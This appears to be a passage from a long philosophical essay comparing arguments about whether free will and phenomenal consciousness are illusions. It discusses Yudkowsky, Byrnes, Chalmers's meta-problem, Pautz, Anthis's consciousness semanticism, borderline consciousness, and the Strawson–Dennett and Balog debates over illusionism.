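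If Yudkowsky's account is right, one part of the belief in free will is like the socks and another is like the mirage. The woman thinks that what happens to the wallet depends on her deliberation, and it does. She may also think that nothing beforehand settled what she would decide, but a brain that hasn't finished comparing its options would give her that impression whether or not it was true. Scientific American's *Is Free Will an Illusion?* likewise argues that intuition gives us no good reason to think our choices are undetermined, and that without intuition's support we lose our main reason for resisting the claim that free will is an illusion. That conclusion follows only if free will requires undetermined choices, which compatibilists deny.

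The account is plausible, but nobody has shown that human brains work this way. *Solution to the free will homework problem* (2019), written by a local discussion group, describes an algorithm that answers questions such as "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast today?" by searching for possible histories, and its answer is yes. The group was much less sure that people do the same. Quite different algorithms could give the same answer, so the fact that one reproduces our intuitions is only weak evidence that people use it. A planning algorithm also doesn't explain why anyone thinks that thieves deserve to suffer, which is closer to the belief that Galen Strawson attacks.

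### The self that seems to decide

Yudkowsky's planner accounts for the options but does little to explain the feeling that someone inside is choosing between them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain that feeling in his essay series *Intuitive Self-Models*. He starts from the idea that the brain is always building models to predict what will happen next. As Byrnes (2026) explains in *The Active Self*, a rock in your hand soon stops surprising you. The specks on an untuned television are unpredictable, but you stop paying attention to them. A live mouse holds your attention and keeps surprising you. Byrnes thinks the brain then treats surprisingness as a property of the mouse, much as we treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls this apparent property "vitalistic force". When a creature's unpredictable movements reliably lead to the same result, as when someone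 reaches for a cup of coffee and drinks it, we also say that the creature wants something.

According to Byrnes, the brain models itself in the same way. It can't predict what it will think of next, but it can predict that its plans will tend towards certain goals. So it represents its decisions as coming from something inside that is alive and wants things, which he calls the Active Self. The surprisingness seems to belong to the Active Self rather than to our ignorance of how it works, so the model leaves no room for a hidden mechanism. Byrnes compares trying to imagine an Active Self that runs on clockwork to trying to imagine a square circle. He concludes that nothing in reality matches the concept of the Active Self, but leaves philosophers to say what free will is, if it is anything.

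In one of his examples, a man trying to quit smoking finds himself emptying his father's bag to get at the cigarettes, then putting everything back. The plan takes skill and foresight, but the man wouldn't say he exercised his free will, and he might even say he wasn't himself. Byrnes's explanation is that we credit the Active Self mainly with the plans we are happy to notice ourselves making. If so, our sense of acting freely is a poor guide to which of our acts involved planning.

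Byrnes supports his view with evidence that the Active Self varies between people. Most of his readers would place it in their heads, but the Roman poet Lucretius put the mind in the breast, and there is a Japanese tradition of locating it below the navel. Some of this evidence is weak, because Byrnes took the idea from Keith Johnstone's 1979 book on improvised theatre and could find no trace of one of the peoples it mentions. But he also cites people who say that meditation has made their sense of an Active Self disappear entirely. They generally say that they are still aware, although their awareness no longer seems to have a particular location. If their reports are right, someone can lose one of the two supposed illusions and keep the other.

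### The meta-problem

Byrnes also explains awareness as a model. The brain can give its full capacity to only one thought at a time, and it represents this limit as a container that holds one thing after another. Unlike the Active Self, this model roughly fits something real. Byrnes doesn't claim to have explained phenomenal consciousness. A reader of *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last essay in the series, agreed that free will and consciousness may both be doubtful parts of our picture of ourselves but didn't think the two were related. The reader also complained that Byrnes had missed the hard part of explaining why consciousness puzzles us, though not by as much as Dennett had.

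In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) treats that task as a research problem in its own right, which he calls the meta-problem: explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. People say that they can't see how it could be physical, that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat, or that someone else might experience red where they experience green. These remarks are behaviour, so if brain mechanisms can explain all human behaviour, they can explain these remarks. In this sense the meta-problem is one of the easy problems, although nobody has solved it.

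Unlike Frankish's illusion problem, the meta-problem doesn't presuppose that phenomenal consciousness is illusory, so people on every side can work on it. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is real and not physical, but he has said that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist.

He also uses the meta-problem to test theories of consciousness. If a mechanism makes us conscious, we would expect it to help explain why we judge that we are. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how closely a system's parts work together as a whole. But the theory allows that a computer simulation with none of this integration could behave exactly as we do, including insisting that it was conscious. So integration seems to have no essential role in producing such statements, which is some reason to doubt that it makes us conscious.

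### The debunking argument

Suppose scientists solved the meta-problem and their explanation never mentioned consciousness. Our belief in consciousness would then look like the traveller's belief in the lake. Chalmers sets out the argument as follows:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
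3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People have made the same kind of argument against belief in gods and in objective moral truths. The second premise relies on the idea that if the explanation for a belief has nothing to do with what the belief is about, it is a matter of luck whether the belief is true. Chalmers thinks that anyone who accepted the conclusion would naturally become an illusionist.

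One reason Chalmers rejects the argument is that he thinks consciousness is part of our beliefs about it. When someone thinks "it tastes like this" while eating a raspberry, the taste itself is part of the thought. A zombie would say the same words and have the same inclination to say them, but it couldn't have that belief. Explaining the words and the inclination would therefore leave part of the belief unexplained, so solving the meta-problem wouldn't establish the first premise.

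This blocks the argument as stated, but it may not reassure many people, because the zombie is just as sure as we are that it has the genuine belief. Someone who worried that she was in its position couldn't rule that out by noting that her beliefs, if genuine, contain real tastes.

Chalmers replies to the second premise that we are directly acquainted with our own consciousness, and that this justifies our beliefs about it whatever caused them. Yudkowsky, using his socks as an example, says that nobody can gain information about a thing without interacting with it. That is plausible for socks, because light has to carry the information from his feet to his eyes. Chalmers can answer that an experience isn't at any distance from the person having it, so nothing has to carry the information. Frankish's objection to acquaintance still applies, but someone who already accepts acquaintance has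 no reason to give it up just because neuroscientists have traced the causes of what we say.

Chalmers adds that much depends on what "independent" means, since an explanation of our beliefs about tables needn't mention tables either.

It is much harder to make the corresponding replies for undetermined choices. A taste might be an ingredient in the thought "it tastes like this", but the absence of earlier causes isn't an ingredient in the woman's thought that she could return the wallet. She also doesn't seem able to be directly acquainted with that absence, because a cause she didn't notice would feel the same to her as no cause. Yudkowsky's method raises the same question about free will and consciousness, but people who believe in consciousness have answers that believers in undetermined choices lack.

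### The coincidence argument

Chalmers admits that these replies leave some discomfort, and he turns the discomfort into a second argument. It concerns our "phenomenal intuitions", by which he means our inclinations to say and judge things about consciousness:

1. Our phenomenal intuitions have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation and are also correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
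3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

The replies about belief and acquaintance don't help here, because the argument is about inclinations, which zombies also have, and not about justification. If a stopped clock shows the right time, someone with other ways of knowing the time could be justified in believing what it shows, but it would still be a coincidence that the clock was right.

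Yudkowsky had made this complaint against Chalmers in 2008. His target was epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain causes experiences but experiences have no effect on anything physical. If it is true, a zombie version of Chalmers could write the same papers about consciousness, word for word, for the same physical reasons. Only the real Chalmers's papers would be right, but the consciousness that made them right would not have caused him to write them. Yudkowsky says the real papers would be right "by a separate and additional miracle".

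Chalmers quotes this passage and takes it seriously. A dualist could reply that laws of nature connect brain processes with experiences, so our intuitions are reliably correct. But then it seems lucky that the laws are as they are, since they might have produced no experiences, or pleasure wherever we now feel pain. Chalmers prefers the view that consciousness itself plays a causal role in the processes that make us talk about it, so his experiences help cause him to write his papers. It may still seem lucky that consciousness plays this role when something else could have. Mørch's theory that experiences are causal powers by nature might remove the luck, if it could show that nothing else can play the role. Chalmers thinks that neither realists nor illusionists yet have a truly satisfactory answer to the charge that their view is absurd.

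### Why oranges don't taste of rotten flesh

Even if the brain's computations could have occurred without consciousness, Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that this makes consciousness a matter of luck. Suppose pain is identical to a certain state of carbon-based cells. Silicon creatures could then run the same computations and say the same things without having pain in our sense, because their states would be made of a different material. They would have a silicon counterpart of pain instead, and if the two differ only in material, it is hardly a miracle that we have the carbon version.

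Pautz thinks there is a real problem only for people who accept three further claims. The first is that experiences are distinct from any physical or functional state of a person. The second is that experiences give us reasons by their nature, as pain gives us a reason to want it to stop. The third is that the physical world is causally closed, so no experience distinct from the physical changes what happens in it.

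He asks us to imagine a world that is physically identical to ours but in which oranges taste like rotten flesh. Because their brains are the same as ours, people there gobble up the oranges and say how delicious they are, which makes no sense given what they are experiencing. In the actual world, people eat what tastes good and spit out what tastes bad, and behaviour matches every other kind of experience in the same way. If experiences are distinct from brain states and have no influence on behaviour, it is hard to see why the laws connecting experiences to brain states should produce such a good match. Pautz calls this the normative harmony problem.

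This improves on Chalmers's version because it specifies what would be miraculous. It also shows what one must give up to avoid the miracle. Some dualists deny that the physical world is closed, so that the taste itself can make people spit the food out, but then physics is incomplete. Someone who identifies experiences with brain states can say that a bad taste is just one that we are disposed to avoid, which makes the match unsurprising. But then she has to give up the idea that pain is bad in its own right. Pautz can't accept this because he thinks it is obvious that some experiences are bad in their own right.

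Pautz argues that denying that there are any experiences may not entirely remove the harmony problem. Illusionists still have to explain how brains can represent something as strange as an experience of pure redness if nobody has ever had one. We can think about unicorns without having met one because we can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn, but we can't build the idea of redness this way if redness as we seem to experience it has no parts and no definition. An illusion of pain might also give us a reason to want it to stop, and illusionists would then have to explain why such reasons match our behaviour. They can reply that a brain can use a simple label for something even if nothing fits it, as Graziano proposes, and that the label gets its meaning from how the brain uses it. Pautz says only that "arguably" no theory of this kind could work, so this part of the case is unfinished.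 He admits he has no good solution to the harmony problem himself.

### Whether the explanation can settle the question

Chalmers hopes that solving the meta-problem will shed light on the hard problem. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, thinks it won't, because each of the main positions on consciousness can explain why we say consciousness is puzzling.

| Position | Why we say that consciousness is puzzling |
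|---|---|
| Consciousness exists and is not physical | Consciousness accompanies the brain processes that make us say it, or does some of the work in them |
| Consciousness exists and is physical | Consciousness is one of those brain processes, and we misdescribe it when we introspect |
| Consciousness does not exist | The brain processes represent something that isn't there |

White argues that we can't tell which of these explanations is correct unless we have already taken a side on the hard problem. A complete account of the brain would list every step leading to the words "consciousness is puzzling", but people could still disagree about whether any of those steps was, or involved, an experience. This difficulty didn't arise with the socks, because everyone agreed on what socks are and could recognise them in the chain.

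White's reply to the debunking argument follows from this. If two theories explain the same evidence, that doesn't show that either is false. The gardener could have made the footprints in a flower bed, but that doesn't prove there was no burglar. Likewise, purely physical processes could perhaps produce everything we say about consciousness, but it doesn't follow that they do so in us.

But when two theories explain the evidence equally well, we usually prefer the one that assumes less. If nothing else pointed to a burglar, we would blame the gardener. White answers that introspection gives us other evidence for consciousness. Illusionists would say it gives us only more of the beliefs that need explaining, while realists would say it gives us the experiences themselves.

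White doesn't deny that the meta-problem could rule out particular theories, and Chalmers's challenge to integrated information theory shows how it might do so before anyone settles the hard problem. It can also make a theory more or less tempting. Before anyone could explain mirages, a traveller who walked to an apparent lake and found no water might have supposed the lake had vanished. Once people understood how hot air bends light, they no longer needed to suppose there had ever been a lake. Illusionists hope for a similar explanation of consciousness, but in the case of the mirage the traveller could also check for water by walking there.

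## Anthis's argument that the definitions are too vague to have an answer

If White is right, even a complete account of the brain wouldn't settle the dispute between realists and illusionists. In *Consciousness Semanticism*, Anthis (2022) argues that the problem is the wording of the question. If nobody has said precisely what "conscious" means, there may be no fact for the two sides to disagree about.

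### The argument

Jacy Reese Anthis complains that debates about consciousness consist largely of "intuition jousting", in which people report what seems obvious to them and nobody changes their mind. His argument is meant to work without intuitions. He accepts that you can attend to your own experience and refer to it, and he thinks this self-reference is arguably beyond doubt. But he denies that there is a general property of being conscious that a bee or a computer program either has or lacks.

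He begins with a test for whether a property exists. Someone with all the relevant knowledge and power must be able to sort things by whether, and to what extent, they have the property. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People define consciousness with phrases such as "what it is like to be" something, and they ask questions such as "Is this entity conscious?"
2. The definitions are imprecise.
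3. The questions imply that consciousness is something precise.
4. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could precisely sort everything by whether, and to what extent, it has that property.
6. So consciousness does not exist.

Anthis thinks we couldn't settle whether something is conscious even if we could look inside it. He imagines that people build a sophisticated AI and understand every detail of how it works, and he asks what they would check to find out whether it is conscious. They would already have all the facts about its workings, but the phrase "what it is like" is too vague to determine which of those facts matter.

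Anthis compares our position to learning a made-up word. I show you a sheet of circles, triangles and squiggles, point to one shape and say, "That is a baltad." You can't tell which of the other shapes are baltads. With more examples you could try to guess the rule I had in mind, but if I had no rule, there is nothing to guess. He thinks the same thing happens when people attend to their own experience and ask whether something else has it. On his view, it wouldn't even make sense to say that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious.

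### A shaken honeybee

Anthis cites evidence that honeybees have something like moods. The biologist Melissa Bateson and colleagues taught bees that one smell came with sugar and another with bitter quinine. They then shook some of the bees, as a badger raiding the hive might, and offered them smells in between. The shaken bees were more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a sign of quinine, much as anxious people are more likely to take an ambiguous remark badly.

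Suppose we ask whether there is anything it is like to be a shaken bee. Defining consciousness as "subjective experience" only replaces one phrase with another. We could define it by examples, such as seeing red, picturing a triangle and feeling joy, but then we need to know what a bee would have to share with us to be conscious. It learns from reward and punishment, and it seems to have something like a bad mood. It can't describe how it feels, and its brain is tiny and built very differently from ours. The examples don't determine which of these similarities and differences count.

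Researchers could still find out how long the bee's mood lasts, and whether it affects foraging as well as reactions to smells. They could also find out whether information from the eyes and antennae comes together in a form that can guide many kinds of action, and whether the bee's brain keeps track of its own state. Anthis would break consciousness down into reinforcement learning, goal-oriented behaviour, mood-like states, complexity and integration, much as biologists broke life down into reproduction, growth and so on. He thinks that once we know how the bee does on each of these, we only have to decide which of them we want the word "conscious" to cover. He would keep using the word, because no other word can yet take over its social role.

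A realist will object that this leaves out what she wanted to know, whether the bee feels distress. She will say that she knows what distress is because she has felt it, and that a being that knew everything would know whether the bee feels it too. Anthis replies that introspection shows her only her own case. He adds that our ancestors got no feedback on their answers to questions like this one, and that people like to believe their minds are special. These replies try to debunk an intuition, so he hasn't avoided intuitions. He admits that his six steps depend on whether we accept or reject the intuition that consciousness exists.

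### Mountains and bald uncles

Baldness is vague too, yet there are bald people. A commenter on *Consciousness semanticism*, SelfAwarePatterns' blog post about the paper, objected that the colour yellow and the Appalachian Mountains have no exact boundaries either, so we would have to deny that they exist too.

Anthis half accepts this. He uses the example of Mount Davidson, which is 282 metres high. Measuring it further won't settle whether it is a mountain. He says wetness and brightness don't exist in the sense his argument uses, but they do exist as loose clusters of similar things, which is all that everyday talk assumes. People don't spend decades researching whether a raincoat is wet, because they understand that the answer depends on how wet something has to be to count as wet. But he thinks people who ask whether a program is conscious expect to discover a hidden fact. He wouldn't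 object if they talked about consciousness as a cluster.

The trouble with this answer is that the six steps don't depend on what people expect. The conclusion follows from the claims that the definitions are imprecise and that existence requires precise sorting, and both apply equally to wetness. So the argument shows that consciousness fails to exist only in the sense in which wetness does, and things still get wet. If people wrongly expected an exact number of drops to separate wet from dry, we would correct their beliefs about wetness, as zoologists corrected people's beliefs about whales.

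Anthis's test for existence also gives odd results. Someone with unlimited knowledge could sort everything perfectly by whether it is a round square, since nothing is. By this test, the property of being a round square exists and the property of being a mountain doesn't. The test measures precision, which isn't what most people mean by existence. Anthis allows for this by saying that readers who dislike his definition can instead ask, "Is consciousness vaguer than we make it out to be?" That is a reasonable question, but someone could answer yes and still think consciousness is as real as mountains. The blog post's author agrees with Anthis about the facts and objects only to saying that consciousness doesn't exist, because readers then think Anthis is denying pain and joy.

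Elsewhere in the paper, Anthis gives a weaker version of the test, which requires only that we could sort the vast majority of things. The concept of a mountain passes, because Everest clearly is one, teaspoons clearly aren't, and only some hills are doubtful. But the concept of consciousness also passes if people clearly have it and teaspoons clearly don't. To avoid this result, Anthis has to say that the definitions don't settle even the case of teaspoons, and he does say that they leave us unable to sort anything except ourselves.

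So Anthis needs consciousness to be much more like a baltad than like a mountain. We know roughly what makes something a mountain and lack only a cut-off, whereas we have no idea what makes something a baltad. Papineau had already argued in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that consciousness has a similar problem. His example is a story about Inuit who had a word for whale oil before traders brought them a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. If the word meant a particular substance, it didn't apply to the new product, but if it meant anything that looked and worked that way, it did. Their earlier use of the word probably didn't settle which it meant. Papineau thinks our concepts of conscious states are vague in a similar way, so scientists will never be able to identify the one material property that makes something conscious.

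The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more confident that we know what we mean by consciousness. In *Borderline consciousness* (2023), he asks readers to look around, pinch the back of one hand, and think about whom they would bring back from the dead. He says these experiences share an obvious property that is missing from facts they know but aren't thinking about, and from the processes that keep them balanced as they walk. The cases without the property help show what he means. If I showed you twenty triangles and called them baltads, then showed you twenty other shapes and said they weren't baltads, you would have a good idea what I meant.

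This works only if the examples have something important in common. Prospectors could collect samples of gold before anyone knew about atoms, and the samples turned out to share an atomic structure. "Star" once covered any bright little thing in the sky, and as astronomers learned that these were of several kinds, people had to decide which to keep calling stars. Anthis expects "consciousness" to turn out like "star". But he concedes in a footnote that researchers might find a circuit that all waking adults share, and that people with it switched off might report that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. In that case, he says, the vagueness wouldn't matter much in practice. He thinks this extremely unlikely, and he may be right, but that is a prediction about brains that can't be derived from the definitions.

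### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many philosophers think that consciousness, unlike baldness, can't have borderline cases. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares it to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives out any light at all. On this view, experiences can vary in intensity without any creature being borderline conscious. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that one creature can be more conscious than another, but they think "conscious" sometimes works like "bent", which applies to a nail as soon as it is bent at all. So even if octopuses are less conscious than people, they may still be definitely conscious.

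Simon argues that if something is a borderline case, there must be a description of it that would show any sufficiently competent speaker why it is borderline. A man who is five foot ten is borderline tall in some settings, and his height explains this. But if zombies are conceivable, a physical description of a creature never shows that it is borderline conscious, because we can conceive of a creature that fits the description and definitely has no experiences. *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (Antony, 2008) argues for a similar conclusion. To think of borderline baldness, we imagine men with less and less hair. Antony thinks nothing can play the role that hair plays here for consciousness. Having a point of view can't, because anything with a point of view is already conscious, and brain structures can't, because our concept doesn't tell us which ones matter.

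If they are right, most theories of consciousness face a problem, because they say that consciousness is, or goes along with, some complicated physical or functional property, and such properties have borderline cases. Antony, in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, points out that if our concept is both sharp and correct, common versions of functionalism, the identity theory and even dualism are false.

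Schwitzgebel reasons in the opposite direction. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line separates the conscious from the rest, or there are borderline cases. Someone who rejects the first two options has to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. He thinks eliminativists usually face this choice too, because most of them accept some less mysterious concept of consciousness that applies to people and not to stones.

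If a sharp line marked a big change, as when water freezes, we would expect many abilities to appear at once. This doesn't always happen as people wake up, come round from an anaesthetic or develop before birth, or when we compare one species with the next. The line could instead mark the arrival of the faintest flicker of experience. Schwitzgebel compares this to the difference between having a penny and having nothing. But it is hard to find a creature with so little experience. Even ants and snails have fairly rich senses, so if they experience anything, they probably experience more than a single grey dot.

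He agrees that we can't imagine what it is like to be a borderline conscious snail. If we try, we imagine a snail with either some faint experience or none. But when we ask what a state is like, we are asking for a state that is definitely like something. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would never see a borderline case, and would be wrong to conclude that there were none. This seems to me a good answer to the argument from imagination. His positive case assumes that consciousness depends on things that come in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. He says that someone who is certain there can be no borderline cases could reject that assumption instead.

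*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) describes how a borderline case of consciousness might arise. A man is watching a loud, colourful basketball game while his neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job. Suppose that consciousness requires a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue. On Mogensen's account, the colours never fade. At some stage it becomes indeterminate whether the man is having the original vivid experience, though he definitely isn't having any other. Similarly, if someone gradually replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, it would at some point be indeterminate whether the statue was still a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of someone else. This lets us describe a borderline case without saying what it is like.

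Mogensen notes that few explicit arguments for a sharp boundary exist and that those of Antony and Simon face significant challenges. One of these challenges is Hall's, which concerns the logic of vagueness and what we can know about vague cases. Surgery may already have produced real cases to argue about. Gauvry (2026), in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences*, discusses hemispherotomy, an operation in which surgeons disconnect one half of the brain but leave it in place.

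The dispute suggests a better argument for eliminativism than the one from vague definitions. If Simon and Antony are right that our concept of consciousness rules out borderline cases, and Schwitzgebel is right that everything in the brain that could make us conscious comes in degrees, then perhaps nothing in the brain fits the concept. That would give us a specific reason to say that consciousness, like witches, doesn't exist. But few people accept both claims. Schwitzgebel rejects the first because he thinks that failing to imagine borderline cases doesn't show that the concept excludes them. The philosopher Michael Tye sees the appeal of both but keeps consciousness, by proposing that all matter has a simple ingredient of it that has no borderline cases, and that only the arrangement needed for full consciousness is vague.

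### Degrees of control

Anthis thinks that morality and free will "evaporate" much as consciousness does. He would ask which notions of free will are most useful in society today, instead of whether free will exists. He is more dismissive of objective moral truth, and won't assign it even a tiny probability because he thinks the idea rests on a mistake about meaning. He leaves the details for other work. He also admits that people more often treat some of these other concepts as useful fictions, and that his argument has no force against concepts used that way. Few philosophers in the PhilPapers survey shared his view of the free will question.

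Control over one's actions comes in degrees. If the woman who kept the wallet had been nine years old, gone two nights without sleep or been prone to compulsive stealing, she would have been less able to recognise reasons and act on them, and there is no exact threshold of this ability at which someone becomes responsible. But we don't find a half-responsible person hard to imagine, as we do a half-conscious snail. English law even recognises some such people, since diminished responsibility can reduce murder to manslaughter. One of the blog's readers asked whether free will is "more like a geometry proof or a frog", meaning something that biologists understand through its development and history without an exact definition. The free will that compatibilists believe in seems to be like the frog, and its vague boundaries are no reason to doubt that people have it.

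More demanding ideas of free will are less vague. Strawson's ultimate responsibility has a clear condition, which is that people must have chosen the character they act from. A libertarian's requirement that a choice be undetermined is also fairly sharp, because any chance of a different outcome is enough. These ideas may be incoherent, or false of us, but vagueness would not be the reason.

Degrees of control are a problem for the story of heaven and hell. Suppose two people have almost the same control over their lives and use it almost equally well, but one goes to heaven and the other to hell. The tiny difference between them can't justify such different fates. The philosopher Theodore Sider has made a similar point about degrees of goodness. Courts can mostly avoid this problem by giving the less responsible person a shorter sentence.

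A similar compromise is harder to find for creatures that may be borderline conscious, because many people think a creature matters only if it feels something. Anthis expects people who stop believing in a hidden fact about consciousness to care more about insects and other small minds. They can decide that they care about learning and mood-like states, and then find out whether bees have them.

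## Why consciousness may differ: whether seeming to feel pain is feeling pain

A decision can feel free when it isn't. For example, someone who carries out a hypnotist's suggestion may be sure that the idea was her own. Many philosophers think nobody can be mistaken about pain in this way, because anyone who seems to herself to be in pain is in pain. If they are right, consciousness can't be an illusion, even if free will is.

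### Galen Strawson on freedom and pain

Galen Strawson argues that nobody can have free will, since nobody can create their own character. But in *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), an essay in The New York Review of Books, he calls the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made. Compared with that denial, he says, any religious doctrine is almost as reasonable as the belief that grass is green.

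Strawson (2010) already gives this reason in *Freedom and Belief*, his book about free will. He writes that someone can seem to see a table without seeing one, whereas anyone who seems to feel pain must really be feeling it. In the essay, he imagines that a hypnotist makes you feel intense pain. He rejects the objection that the pain is illusory because nothing has injured you. He argues that you could be wrong about the injury, but that if you seem to feel pain, you are in pain.

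The same test gives a different result for freedom. A person outside the cake shop, deciding whether to give her last ten pounds to Oxfam, may feel that the choice is entirely up to her. Strawson accepts that she has this feeling, but whether she is ultimately responsible depends on how she came to have her character, and she can't learn that from the feeling. Since ultimate responsibility isn't a feeling, she can seem to have it and be wrong. Strawson's views on consciousness and freedom are therefore consistent, even if one of them is false.

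Strawson told Life & Letters, a University of Texas magazine, in 2018 that he is a "full-on materialist", and he thinks experiences are wholly physical events in the brain. He thinks illusionists make the same mistake as Descartes, who thought we know enough about matter to be sure that it can't be conscious. Strawson says physics gives us equations for how matter behaves but doesn't tell us what matter is like in itself. If so, Frankish can't reject phenomenal properties because they don't appear in the equations. Strawson accepts that we don't understand how a brain state could be a taste, but he thinks this shows how little we know about brains.

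Strawson also rejects the compromise that consciousness exists but is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. He compares it to a theory that consciousness is really just pizza. Someone who held this theory could insist that she believed in consciousness, since pizza exists, but we know what consciousness is like and we know that it isn't pizza. The pizza theory is easy to dismiss because nobody can say what pizza would explain about the mind. A theory that connects pain with avoiding injury, groaning and wanting relief is much more plausible, so Strawson still needs to show that it leaves something out.

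### Heat and pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) compares pain with heat to explain why we might be fallible about heat but not about pain. Heat is the motion of molecules, and it usually produces a certain sensation in us, but each can occur without the other. A hand that has just been in snow can feel hot under a cold tap, and a fire would be hot even if no creatures existed to feel it. We can be wrong about heat because we detect it through the sensation. Kripke thinks that no further sensation comes between us and our pain, so anyone whose situation, from the inside, is exactly as it would be if she were in pain is in pain.

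Kripke illustrates the difference between heat and pain by imagining what God would have to do to create each. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, and making creatures that feel this motion as heat is a further step. To create pain, God has to make creatures feel it, and nothing more is needed.

Kripke argued against the identity theory, which in its simplest form holds that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres. If pain and the firing are the same thing, neither could exist without the other. Yet it seems possible for the fibres to fire without any pain. It can also seem possible for molecular motion to exist without heat, but when we think we are imagining this, we are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat. The same explanation fails for pain, because if nobody felt the firing as pain, there would be no pain. Kripke thought this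 was a strong argument against the usual forms of materialism.

In a related argument, John Searle said that scientists could reduce heat to molecular motion because they set aside how heat feels and kept the cause of that feeling. If they did this with pain, they would set aside the feeling they wanted to understand. Searle concluded that with consciousness, the appearance is the reality.

Strawson agrees with Kripke and Searle that seeming to be in pain is being in pain, but he disagrees with Kripke about materialism. An illusionist can reject the view all three share and still accept much of Kripke's reasoning. The illusionist can argue that if no physical state could be what we take pain to be, and everything is physical, then nothing is what we take pain to be.

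### What "seeming" can mean

Illusionists understand "I seem to be in pain" as expressing a judgment or a disposition to make one. On this view, it is more like saying that the last bus seems to have gone, which is a conclusion drawn from an empty bus stop, than saying that the soup seems salty, which usually reports a taste. Judgments can be false, so seeming to feel pain in this sense doesn't entail feeling it.

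Chalmers accepts that this makes strong illusionism coherent, though he thinks it is wrong. He points out that most of us wrongly think we see everything in front of us in full detail. We can explain this mistake without supposing that we have a special experience of detail at the edges of our vision, because we may only be judging wrongly that we have one. Strong illusionists say the same about all experiences.

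An illusion involves more than a judgment, however. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and no longer judge them unequal. Kammerer, in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, uses this to distinguish an illusion from a mere false belief. Someone who believes, without looking, that two lines differ in length will drop the belief when she learns otherwise, but her visual system will keep representing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal whenever she looks at them. Illusionists can likewise say that introspection keeps representing us as having feels, however firmly we believe in illusionism.

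Kammerer thinks that most illusionist theories are of two types. In one, introspection adds something false, as vision does with the Müller-Lyer lines. In the other, it only leaves something out, and we are tempted to draw the wrong conclusion. His example of the second type is a stage trick in which a woman sits against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience can't see a head, and some people conclude that she doesn't have one. Spectators who know the trick can avoid this mistake, even though they still can't see a head. Similarly, Graziano thinks that our inner model of attention leaves out the brain's machinery, and we conclude that awareness has none. Kammerer argues that the illusion of consciousness adds something false, as Pereboom suggests.

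A realist will reply that the unequal look of the Müller-Lyer lines is itself an experience. The illusionist can answer that it is only a representation, and that a computer measuring lines in a photograph could make the same error without experiencing anything. Illusionists need it to be possible for an illusion to persist after we know it is one, and the Müller-Lyer lines are evidence that this happens. But they aren't evidence that an illusion can occur without an experience, so they can't settle this disagreement.

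Dennett answered Strawson's essay in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He insisted that consciousness exists but isn't what most people think it is. He wrote that it seems to many people who reflect on their minds that they are directly acquainted with qualia, but they could be wrong unless they have "something like papal infallibility". He compared Strawson to a cancer patient who thinks he knows something fundamental about cancer because he has it.

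The comparison with cancer is unfair in one respect, because people can have cancer for years without feeling anything, and nobody thinks a tumour consists of how it feels. But it does show that having something doesn't tell us everything about it. Strawson, for instance, believes his pains are physical, and he didn't find that out by having them.

In his reply, Strawson pointed out that Dennett had once allowed that it really seems to us that we have qualia. Dennett later wrote that there are "no real seemings" and that our judgments are about qualia in the way novels are about their characters. Rabbit Angstrom, the hero of John Updike's novels, seems like a real person, but no such person exists to do the seeming. Strawson took this as proof that Dennett denies consciousness. Dennett did come to deny seeming in Strawson's sense, and he had to, because a felt appearance of pain is already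 a feeling. But he could still say that there are real judgments about pain, just as there are real novels about Rabbit.

### Balog's objections

Balog (2023) argues in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that illusionism sounds coherent only when we describe it from the outside, in terms of brains and their representations. In the first person, it becomes "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience such as the smell of lavender. She thinks anyone who understands this sentence can see that it is false. Like Chalmers, she holds that an experience is part of our thoughts about it, since we form those thoughts by attending to the experience itself.

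Balog compares this with Descartes's argument that he could not be wrong that he was thinking. If I reflect on my thought that new intelligent species might come into being, I can't be wrong about having it and really be thinking about maple syrup. If I could be wrong about that, I would have no reason to trust any of my reasoning, including about illusionism. An illusionist might say that introspection is reliable about thoughts but unreliable about feelings. Balog replies that the illusionist then has to explain this difference, and why our thoughts about experiences seem to contain those experiences if they don't.

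An illusionist could explain part of the difference. A computer can keep an accurate record of its own calculations, so it isn't mysterious that a brain could keep track of its thoughts without there being anything it is like to do so. But Balog is right that illusionists have more than one illusion to explain. Her first-person argument isn't decisive, because it assumes that a thought about an experience contains the experience, which illusionists deny. Balog says that anybody who can form such thoughts knows that they contain the experience, but if illusionists are right, people would be sure of this even though it was false.

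Balog's other objection concerns where our concepts of experiences come from, and resembles Pautz's worry about how a brain could represent redness if nobody has ever experienced it. Balog says we can explain the concept of a ghost as people misunderstanding certain appearances, but this won't work for the smell of lavender, which is itself an appearance. If our concepts pick out an enormous range of feels that nothing has ever had, it is hard to see how. If they pick out nothing, our thoughts about feels are "meaningless mental junk", which they don't seem to be. Frankish suggests that these concepts could get their content from their role in our mental lives, including their links to perception and behaviour. Balog calls this hand-waving. The explanation is certainly unfinished, but that doesn't make it contradictory.

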